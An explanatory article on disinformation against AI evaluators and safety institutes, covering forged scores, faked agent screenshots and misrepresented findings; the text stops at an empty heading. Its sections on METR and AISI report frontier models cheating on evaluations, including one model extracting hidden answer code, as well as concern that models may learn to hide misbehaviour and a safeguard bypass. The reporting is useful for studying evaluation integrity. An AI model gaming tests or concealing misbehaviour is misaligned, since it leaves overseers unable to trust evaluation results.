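# Disinformation campaigns against AI evaluators, safety institutes and their findings

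## What AI evaluators publish and what counts as disinformation about it

AI evaluators are organisations that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also investigate incidents in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Governments, companies and investors act on their results. A disinformation campaign against them would invent or distort test results, forge or alter internal documents, or spread false accounts of incidents. It would aim to discredit the evaluators or to alarm a government into a harmful decision. Tobacco companies ran similar campaigns against medical research from the 1950s on.

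The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body set up in 2023. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 "frontier" systems, the most capable models of their time. It sometimes tests models with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and AISI reported that the model trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. METR, a non-profit, tests models and investigates incidents. Private firms do similar work for clients, and the laboratories that build the models test them before anyone outside sees them.

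These bodies mostly publish evaluations of named models and papers on method, and less often incident reports. They also publish the weaknesses of their own work. In 2026 AISI published an account of an incident in its own testing and a post reporting that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Individual results come with similar warnings. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment in April 2026, AISI cautioned that the model was not necessarily bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck earlier, in the office network. Publishing these limitations is good practice, but it also gives hostile readers plenty of material to quote.

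### One finding, from test runs to decisions

AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for models to find.

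AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the range from 10 to 13 November 2026. The model broke in on all 12 runs. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

On 1 December, AISI published a blog post for general readers, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and a supporting technical report. The post qualifies this result. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe what a member of the public could get the models to do. Nobody was defending the network during the runs, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

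NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which addressed every organisation in the country. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarised the agency's advice to IT teams as to reduce what they expose to the internet. AISI also said that the result supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability, which triggers the company's strictest safeguards.

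OpenAI launched the model during the eighteen days between the last test run and the publication. Only a few people know the result during such a gap. A forged summary or a selective leak would be hard to challenge then, because the evaluator has not yet published anything to compare it with.

Evaluators can also reach results that look contradictory without anyone lying. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports a success rate of 39% on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero on the top tier, "Elite". These figures and AISI's "every completed run" can both be right, because AISI measured whether a model could get through one simulated, undefended network, and Irregular measured whether it could find new flaws in real software and hardware. Without that context, the difference could pass for proof that one of the two had made its numbers up.

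### What rests on such findings

Release decisions can depend on evaluation results. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of internal tests it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also delayed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI later concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, after the model had built an attack that escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

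Governments have acted on less public evidence. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes how the company shut both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The concern arose from a cybersecurity risk that Amazon researchers had identified. The government never published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time. Fortune (2026) reported that some access to Mythos 5 returned in late June, once Anthropic had satisfied the administration. The remaining restrictions ended on 30 June, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Nobody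 has shown that anything in the episode was false, but it establishes that a technical report about a model's weaknesses can lead to a product being withdrawn worldwide for more than two weeks, on grounds that outsiders cannot inspect.

Most testing is voluntary. AISI works with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft by agreement, and the White House has a voluntary framework for AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, described a race to decide which groups will be accepted as outside evaluators. Some officials and executives objected that the existing groups are too close to the laboratories. Henry Papadatos, who directs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' efforts were good but rested only on "their goodwill". An evaluator in this position can lose its access without any change in the law if the companies, or the officials who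 pressure them, stop regarding it as respectable.

Legislation could change that, though Curi found in September 2026 that people generally did not expect Washington to act soon. If Congress required models to pass a test before release, a finding that now informs a company's choice could determine whether the company may sell its product, and people would have more to gain from faking or discrediting it.

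### Telling disinformation from criticism

People with a lot at stake will dispute evaluators' findings, and most of that argument is legitimate. Honest critics say what they believe about an evaluator's work and take responsibility for it, though they may be harsh, self-interested or mistaken. Open lobbying is an attempt to persuade officials that discloses who is paying for it. A company that tells a Senate committee that AISI's tests are unrealistic is lobbying openly, and the senators can discount the claim because they know who is making it.

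Misinformation is false material that the person spreading it believes. The Queensland University of Technology's *Explainer Paper* gives rumours and mistaken claims as typical cases. Disinformation is false or deceptive material from someone who knows it is false, or who hides who is behind it in order to mislead. An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or policy that conceals who is running it, and it can consist entirely of true statements.

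Ordinary imprecision does not belong in any of the hostile categories. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, and three days later Axios wrote that the model had reached them. The two statements differ in meaning, but a reporter can lose that distinction when summarizing in a single sentence.

Outsiders can seldom see what the spreader of a claim knows, so a definition of disinformation based on that knowledge is hard to apply. They can instead ask whether the claim is false, whether its source is hidden, and whether its spread is coordinated. A "yes" to any one of these questions proves little. Honest people often make false claims, and campaign groups regularly coordinate in the open. Whistleblowers hide their names for good reason, though withholding a name differs from inventing one, as a lobbyist might. Suspicion should grow with each "yes", and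 above all when someone has deliberately disguised the source or the coordination.

Suppose a safety institute reports that a model passed a hacking test in nine runs out of ten. A network engineer writes on her blog, under her own name, that the result is worthless because the test network had an outdated firewall. The firewall was current, and she misread the technical report. Her claim is false, but she hasn't hidden anything or organised anyone, so it is misinformation at worst. The institute should point her to the right page and perhaps consider why an expert misread it.

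Suppose that a "Centre for Model Assurance", with a website three weeks old, publishes a supposed internal memo from the same institute that records only two passes for the model. Sixty accounts, most opened that month, post the memo within an hour in nearly the same words. An investment fund paid for the site but isn't named on it. The institute's logs show nine passes. The answer to all three questions is yes, so this is disinformation. If the memo were genuine, and the institute had recorded two passes but published nine, the fund would still be running an influence operation, because it hid its funding of the site and used false accounts. But the memo's content would be true and important, and the institute would itself be misleading the public if it responded only by exposing the fund.

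Whether a claim is false is often the hardest question to settle, because the proof usually lies in transcripts of the test runs. An evaluator may have good reason to withhold them, since a full record of a successful attack would show others how to repeat it.

### Who could gain, and in which direction

The possible adversaries have different interests, and several could benefit from one lie at one time and the opposite lie at another. A motive to spread disinformation is not evidence that any of them has done so.

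A rival state might want other countries to distrust AISI and CAISI, particularly when they have published unflattering assessments of its companies' models. It might also welcome a false alarm that led the US government to restrict an American model. AI companies and the political groups they fund have an interest in doubt about findings on their own products and, less obviously, in alarm about a competitor's. Campaigners for stricter rules could be tempted to exaggerate an incident, or to share a dramatic document without checking it, because they believe the danger is real even if the document is fake. Traders with no view about AI can bet on a share price rising or falling and profit from a false report that moves it that way before the correction arrives.

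These motives reflect two conflicting aims, discrediting an evaluator and provoking an overreaction. Discrediting an evaluator can be slow, and it does not require the audience to believe a particular story, only to conclude that the experts disagree or that the testers are biased. Provoking an overreaction depends on people trusting the evaluator, because a forged AISI result frightens ministers only if they believe AISI. The forgery also has to work quickly, before the evaluator can deny it. One operation can still serve both aims, because when a false alarm is exposed, some of the embarrassment falls on the evaluator it was attributed to, even if the evaluator had nothing to do with it.

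### Baum's forecast of 2018

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group, developed an early version of this concern in two 2018 papers on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. None of today's government evaluators existed then. Baum explained in *October Newsletter* that *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* set out the problem and its companion paper set out the remedies.

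Baum drew on the example of cigarette makers, who had found that they could make regulation seem premature by keeping alive the idea that the science was unsettled, without proving their product safe. Makers of fossil fuels and industrial chemicals later did the same. He thought the method might work even better for AI. Many of the people who understand the technology best earn their living by building it, as if agronomists who grow tobacco were the ones studying lung cancer. Honest scepticism about superintelligence was already common among computer scientists, so a campaign could use their doubts. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so evidence about it cannot settle much. And some of the companies with most to lose also ran the search engines and social networks through which the public would follow the argument.

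At the time he found no advertising campaigns and few personal attacks on researchers, and he cited one writer who had apologised for making such an attack. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) reports "only hints of such behavior by AI corporations". The paper uses "misinformation" more broadly than most writers do, to include positions in an open debate that later turn out to be wrong. That is too broad for disputes about test results, because an evaluator's careful estimate would count as misinformation if it later needed correcting.

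The existence of evaluators has changed Baum's argument in two ways. First, a sceptic in 2018 was disputing a forecast, and nobody could prove the sceptic wrong. Logs can now show whether a model broke into a network in 12 runs out of 12, so it is harder to keep claiming that nothing is settled. Second, a forecast gave a forger little to work with, whereas someone can fake a results table or an internal memo. The tobacco comparison fits false alarms less well, because cigarette makers wanted governments to do nothing. Baum allowed that governments and "even concerned citizens" might also spread disinformation to steer the debate their own way, but he had no case to study.

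## Invented test results

In early 2026, a screenshot of test scores for DeepSeek V4, an unreleased Chinese model, spread on X. It showed 83.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, which would have put V4 ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It also referred to scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI. According to BestHub's *DeepSeek V4 Benchmark Leak Fuels Talk of a New Coding King*, a republished summary that garbles some details, Epoch's director Jaime Sevilla replied that nobody had evaluated V4 on FrontierMath.

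Sevilla's denial showed that the table was fake, but V4's score of 99.4% on AIME 2026, an American school mathematics competition, did not. Other readers made the popular argument that the score was impossible, because 119 right answers out of 120 make 99.2% and 120 make 100%. The competition has 30 questions across its two papers, so this argument assumes four attempts per question. Testers often put each question to a model several times and average the results. Sixteen attempts per question would give 480 graded answers, and 477 out of 480 is 99.4%.

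Testing the real model didn't settle the matter either. CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro in April and measured 74% on SWE-bench Verified, almost ten points below the 83.7% in the screenshot. But CAISI warns that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it gives models different instructions, supporting software and limits on how much text they can process. Anyone defending the screenshot's figure could have quoted that warning.

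### How many clean runs it takes

Claims about rare behaviour are even harder to disprove. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a different answer each time. Suppose a forger reports that a model tries to sabotage its own test in 2% of runs, and a checker repeats the test 50 times without seeing any sabotage. If the claim were true, each run would have a 98% chance of being clean, and the chance of 50 clean runs would be 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the checker's result is only weak evidence against the claim.

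A reasonable target is enough runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, if the claim is true. The chance of missing it every time must then fall to 5%. Writing p for the claimed rate and n for the number of runs, this means (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a claimed rate of 2%, the checker needs 149 clean runs. For 0.1%, the checker needs 2,995. Dividing three by the rate gives a quick approximation. Higher claimed rates take fewer runs to test, and five are enough if the forger says that the model misbehaves half the time.

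These runs can be expensive. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy is $168. At that price, 149 runs would cost about $25,000 and 2,995 runs about $500,000, while the forger has spent almost nothing.

The forger can also lower the claimed rate, since no number of clean runs can show that the rate is zero. After 500 clean runs, a rate of 2% is very unlikely, because it would produce such a streak only about once in 24,000 attempts. But if the forger says the rate was nearer 0.1%, the same 500 runs would have missed the behaviour about 61% of the time.

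All of this assumes that the checker has repeated the test in the report. A forger can always deny that by claiming that the original test used a longer prompt or an earlier version of the model, or let the model work for six hours instead of two. Differences like these do change results, so the reply sounds reasonable, and a forger who never ran a test can keep inventing new ones. A checker should therefore probably ask for the full setup and the logs before paying for any runs. Someone who has published an exact setup can no longer change it, and if they refuse to publish one, outsiders have no test to repeat.

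### Honest scores that disagree

A fake number is easier to defend when real numbers vary widely. DeepSeek's own tests put V4 about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two used different tests, as AISI and Irregular did for GPT-6 Astra. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to make sure it was running the model correctly.

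Claude Fable 5 produced a much larger gap on the same questions in June 2026. Anthropic's filters screened requests to the model about subjects such as biology and hacking. When a filter blocked a question, the tester could either record a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing firm Vals AI scored it both ways. Fable 5 got 93% on GPQA Diamond and came second when the older model filled in, but got 56% and came 94th when refusals counted as failures. Either figure could mislead people if quoted without explanation, and a forger who made up a score of 75% could plausibly blame an unusual setting.

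Test scores also depend on computing budgets. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a blog post critical of METR, cites a June 2026 AISI evaluation in which scores varied with the number of attempts and the amount of text the models could use.

Published scores can even change within a day. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first listed the model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2%, according to archived copies. By 5:20 that afternoon the figure was 2%, and the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance. A screenshot of the earlier page would have been genuine but contradicted the official source. The archived copies could confirm it, but most screenshots of test results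 have no such backup.

### What outsiders cannot test

The public could not check any new claim about Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026, because the model was unavailable. Even AISI lost access to systems it was evaluating, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*. Only a small group of partners had ever had access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

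The redeployed model was also different. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter, which blocks the bypass Amazon's researchers had found in more than 99% of cases. Anyone who repeated Amazon's test in July would therefore have seen the bypass fail nearly every time, although the report was genuine. If the company has changed the model between tests, a failed repetition can discredit a true finding as easily as a false one.

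Evaluators also often keep their questions secret, because a model that has seen the answers in training will score well without having the ability. FrontierMath has 350 problems, of which Epoch AI has published only a few, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Outsiders must then trust the people who hold the rest. That trust was strained in January 2025, after OpenAI had announced a score of just over 25% for its unreleased model o3. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the test's development. Secrecy can also hide mistakes. *Why the Leaderboard Lies*, a guide to reading such scores, reports that Epoch corrected the test in June 2026 after its own audit found errors in 42% of the problems.

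Invented test results are harder to disprove when the test questions are secret and the model is closed, because testing the model means sending the questions to its developer. Anthropic kept all prompts sent to Fable 5 for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on those terms. If someone had invented an ARC score for Fable 5, there would have been no official score to check it against.

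People also withhold evidence because it is dangerous or classified. The government's letter to Anthropic gave no details of its concern, and the company had at first received only verbal evidence, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The day before, Senator Mark Warner had said that the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) told him Mythos had, within hours, broken into "almost all" of the classified systems it was tested against. No government agency had publicly confirmed this when IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* appeared. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* found no published report, technical bulletin or description of the method behind it.

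Warner is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee and made the statement under his own name, so people can at least hold him to it. Nobody has shown he was wrong. But if an anonymous account had posted the same sentence as a leak, the public would have had no way to test it. A forger can also withhold evidence by saying that publishing it would help attackers, which is the same reason an honest evaluator can give.

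### Reflection 70B

Checking can be much quicker when the model is public, as the case of Reflection 70B shows. Matt Shumer, who ran the startup HyperWrite, announced the model on 5 September 2024. It was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that he said he had improved with further training, and he called it "the world's top open-source model". According to Davison, in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*, Shumer also said that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on every test he had tried.

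Shumer had put the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, so people could download them and run the tests. According to Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis had done so by the end of that weekend. It found that Reflection performed about as well as Llama 3 70B and significantly worse than Llama 3.1 70B, the model Shumer said he had improved. Shumer blamed a faulty upload. Artificial Analysis then tested a private copy that ran on the developers' side, and could not reach his scores with that either.

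Shumer apologised five days after the launch, but the explanation did not come until early October. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data, then published a post-mortem along with the weights, the data and the test code. The figures below come from VentureBeat (2024), which printed Chaudhary's new measurements beside the original claims.

| Test | Claimed at launch | Chaudhary's new measurement |
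|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Chaudhary said that a bug in the scoring code had inflated some results, including the two mathematics scores. He claimed to have reproduced all but two of the scores, but Yuchen Jin, whose company had helped host the model, noted that at least four had changed. A Reddit user pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model and present it as the old one. The Decoder (2024) quotes Shumer's admission that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported". Critics called the episode a fraud, while Chaudhary described a rushed launch with many mistakes. Outsiders had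 established that the model underperformed long before anyone could say why.

The testers could do this because they had the weights. They did not need Shumer's permission, and nobody could switch the model off or quietly change a downloaded copy. The private copy was much harder to judge, because a tester who sends questions to someone else's computer cannot see which model is answering. Some users suspected that this service was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude, which Chaudhary denied. Public weights settle a claim only if they belong to the model the claim was about, and Shumer disputed that they did when he blamed the upload.

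If he had announced the same scores for a model that he never released, Artificial Analysis would have had no model to test. People could have doubted him, but he could have kept promising a release. The DeepSeek V4 screenshot was a roughly similar case, except that the person who posted it didn't control the model.

### Faked transcripts and screenshots

Faked screenshots of an AI system apparently plotting against people need no statistics and spread further than faked score tables. Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, screenshots of agents asking for private channels that humans could not read had made headlines, and Elon Musk wrote of "the very early stages of the singularity". *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a researcher traced the three most viral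 screenshots. Two led back to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

A missing post is easy to expose because anyone can look for it on the site. The other two were harder to expose because a person can supply the idea behind a real post. The site's security was also so poor that people could post under any agent's name. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) estimates human involvement from the timing of posts. The agents' software activated them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas people prompt an agent whenever they like. Li measured the gaps between each account's posts and divided their standard deviation, a measure of spread, by their average.

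For example, an account with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours has an average gap of 4 hours and a ratio of about 0.2. Gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12, 0.5 and 7.2 hours have the same average but a ratio above 1. Li classified accounts with a ratio under 0.5 as probably autonomous and those with a ratio over 1 as probably under human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% fell in the first group and 55% in the second. None of the six viral episodes that Li examined began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four traced back to accounts with signs of human involvement, one resulted from the platform's design, and one had an unclear origin.

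Li was able to check the method after the site went offline for 44 hours, because owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing made up 88% of those that posted in the first six hours after the outage, against 37% overall, as one would expect if people were actively running them. The method gives only probabilities about accounts and cannot prove who wrote a particular post. Li also found no significant link between irregular timing and other suspected signs of human control, such as promotional language.

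Asking the company concerned has exposed other fakes. At the end of March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released part of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. An image resembling a Claude blog post then appeared on X, and people used it to claim the leak was an April Fools' prank. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) could not find the source of the image, which broke off mid-sentence. On 2 April Anthropic confirmed to the fact-checkers that the leak was real and the result of human error.

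Careless errors have also exposed forgeries. In June 2024 a post on X appeared to show a Russian propaganda account that had run out of ChatGPT credit and published an error message containing its secret instructions. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) explains that the message contained invalid code and got the model's name wrong. The original post had three likes and five reposts in one screenshot, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. If a more careful forger had fixed the code and the name, OpenAI could still have compared the message with its own systems, but it would have been asking the public to trust a company with an obvious interest in the answer.

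Original logs are better evidence than screenshots, but they can also contain fakes. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026. It found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

### Forged reports from real evaluators

A forger could exploit an evaluator's credibility by putting its name on a false report. Web searches in December 2026 found no confirmed case of a forged report in the name of AISI or METR. None of the searches looked specifically for forged CAISI reports, so they provide little evidence about CAISI. They would probably also have missed a forgery sent privately to a minister or an investor.

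METR (2026) described attacks on its systems that year, including a stolen access key and attempts to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. METR mentions no forged report and believes the attackers saw no sensitive information. In at least one of the two incidents, the attackers seemed to want money or access to advanced models.

Invented scores have been more common than forged reports. In April 2026, Blockchain.News' *Benchmark Accuracy Controversy* relayed a complaint by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, that many viral "leaks" of new models came with made-up results. Some were easy to spot because the forger had not checked what current models score. Forging an AISI report is riskier because AISI can check its files and deny that the report is real. It could do so more convincingly if it digitally signed everything it published. A forger can avoid such a denial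 by inventing the institute as well as the result.

An anonymous news blog has already reported real test results as invented. It covered the announcement of an AISI report on tests of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol under the headline *Fictional Tweet Claims UK AISI Evaluated Next-Gen AI Models*, and called the post "simulated" and both the models and the report fictional. Both models exist, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) is on the institute's website. The blog's text reads as if a language model wrote it without knowing about either release, which would make it an error rather than a campaign. Still, anyone who found the blog first would have read that a genuine safety finding was fictional.

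## Real findings misrepresented

A campaign against an evaluator can misrepresent a real result instead of forging one. The evaluator then cannot deny the numbers, because they are its own. Tobacco companies spent years preparing to reduce the impact of a passive-smoking study by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO). These preparations became public when lawsuits in the United States forced the companies to release their internal papers.

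### The passive-smoking study

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) compared 650 non-smokers who had lung cancer with 1,542 who did not, in seven European countries. Philip Morris feared that the results would lead to new restrictions on smoking in Europe, according to *Tobacco industry efforts subverting International Agency for Research on Cancer's second-hand smoke study* (Ong and Glantz, 2000), which draws on company papers and interviews with IARC's researchers. The study cost about $2 million over ten years. Philip Morris planned to spend as much in a single year opposing it, and up to $4 million on its own research.

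A Philip Morris memo from 1993, five years before the results came out, listed delaying the study or its release among the company's aims, The Independent reported. The plan covered science, the press and governments, and its scientific part included an attempt to change the rules of epidemiology. Between 1994 and 2000, apparently independent seminars in several countries promoted "Good Epidemiology Practices", according to UCSF (2001), the university where Glantz worked. The industry wanted these rules to dismiss any increase in risk smaller than a doubling. Under such a rule, passive smoking could never have counted as a cause of lung cancer, however many people a study included. Lawyers and executives, rather than scientists, controlled the industry's research on smoke, according to a history of the industry's methods published by the European Environment Agency (EEA).

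On 8 March 1998 the Sunday Telegraph ran a story headlined "Passive smoking doesn't cause cancer – official". The newspaper accused WHO of withholding a study and suggested that other people's smoke might even protect against the disease. The full study did not appear in a journal until October, so for seven months readers could not check the story against it.

### How the headline reversed the result

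IARC's main result was that people married to smokers were an estimated 16% more likely to get lung cancer than people whose husbands or wives did not smoke, a relative risk of 1.16. The 95% interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.93 to 1.44, or from a 7% lower risk to a 44% higher one. The figures for smoke at work were almost the same, at 1.17 with an interval of 0.94 to 1.45.

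The interval includes 1, which stands for no difference, so the result was not statistically significant, as WHO itself said. The headline depends on two invalid inferences, from "no significant increase" to "no increase", and from there to "doesn't cause cancer".

Significance is a statement about chance. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Anyone can work out the figure for IARC's study from the published interval. Relative risks behave best on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is the width of the interval divided by 3.92:

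standard error = (ln 1.44 − ln 0.93) / 3.92 ≈ 0.11

The estimate, ln 1.16, is about 0.15, which is 1.33 standard errors above zero. If passive smoking were harmless, chance would produce a result at least that far from zero, in either direction, about 18% of the time. Chance could explain this result, but the data fit a real increase in risk better than no effect.

The study was also too small to settle the question. A 1997 review in the *British Medical Journal* had pooled 37 earlier studies and found that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 24%, with a confidence interval of 13% to 36%. If the true increase were 24%, a study as precise as IARC's would still fail to reach statistical significance about half the time. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an increase of about 23% and an interval of roughly 13% to 34%, so the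 study that supposedly showed passive smoking to be harmless left the earlier estimate almost unchanged and made it slightly more precise.

One of IARC's results did show a statistically significant lower risk, for people exposed to smoke as children (relative risk 0.78, confidence interval 0.64 to 0.96). An honest sceptic could ask about that result, but it was one of several comparisons, and few people would conclude from it that exposure to smoke is good for children.

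WHO and IARC called the newspaper's interpretation "false and misleading", but The Independent reported that it spread anyway. In Bangladesh, British American Tobacco sent the article to a newspaper that refused cigarette advertisements. The journalist may have misread the summary, as many people misunderstand statistical significance. The tobacco companies are harder to excuse, because they had planned for years to neutralise the study and had used seminars that looked independent.

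### "No significant uplift"

AI evaluators use "uplift" to mean the improvement in people's performance on a dangerous task when they have a model's help. In a hypothetical trial, 20 novices attempt a laboratory procedure with only the internet, and 20 others also have a model. Four succeed in the first group and eight in the second. The success rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points worse with the model to 48 points better. The evaluator can correctly write that it found no significant uplift.

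A company that wants to sell the model could shorten this result to "no uplift", and a campaigner could announce that the model doubles a novice's chances. Both would be using the evaluator's own figures, but the trial was too small to support either claim. A trial would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 20% to 40%.

The everyday meaning of "significant" adds to the confusion. When METR (2026) wrote that it believed GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art", it meant that the model was not far ahead of others. METR based this on test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, because its own measurement had gone wrong.

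### Eleven hours or 270

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR calculates this from more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the time horizon it calculated depended on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

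| How METR treated cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

For example, suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester drops those runs. Depending on that choice, the task is beyond the model's time horizon, within it or exactly on it. If this happens on most of the longest tasks, the tester has to guess where the model would start to fail among tasks longer than any in the test.

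METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Someone could still quote the 270 hours to frighten a minister, the 11 to reassure one, or both as evidence that METR does not know what it is doing. METR's scoring rule had made a smaller difference before. gentic.news reported that GPT-5.4 scored about 5.7 hours by the standard method, and more than double that if its cheating runs counted. The same article makes the common mistake of describing the time horizon as how long a model can work on its own. The hours are the time that people would need for the task, and a model may finish it much faster.

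The rest of METR's report would be just as easy to quote selectively, as people have done with stolen emails. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught the model's bad behaviour, since this suggests that the company would also catch something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to hide it. A reader who saw only one of these remarks would misunderstand METR's view. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. It said that it had not changed its conclusions as a result, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The approval requirement does limit METR's independence, and critics are entitled to raise it.

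### Cheating rates

In July 2026 AISI published its own figures on cheating in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network while following set rules. AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules forbid, such as searching the internet for the solution. A language model screened records of the runs for cheating and may have missed some, so AISI describes the rates as lower bounds.

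AISI gives the rates in a chart, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists them as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, each over 475 runs. AISI wrote that every model "attempted to cheat", which the headline shortens to "cheated". AISI also reviews transcripts by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the results it publishes, but a reader who sees only the headline might conclude that the published scores are inflated. AISI is partly responsible for this, because it wrote under its own title that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, while the analysis covers only cyber tests.

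The rates are also too close together for a reliable ranking. GPT-5.4 cheated in about 67 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 60, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With 475 runs per model, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, or more if the models repeated the same tasks. The five-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 is more likely to be real.

Someone could even present AISI's findings as contradicting METR's. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any earlier public model, whereas AISI measured a lower cheating rate for it than for GPT-5.4. But METR used software tasks and AISI used hacking tasks, with different rules and instructions. METR warns that wording can affect how often a model cheats. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 hacking challenges with three sets of instructions,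 from no warning against cheating to a severe one. It reports that cheating is routine on such tests, though earlier audits of the same benchmark had found it in only 0.3% to 3.4% of runs.

### CAISI and DeepSeek

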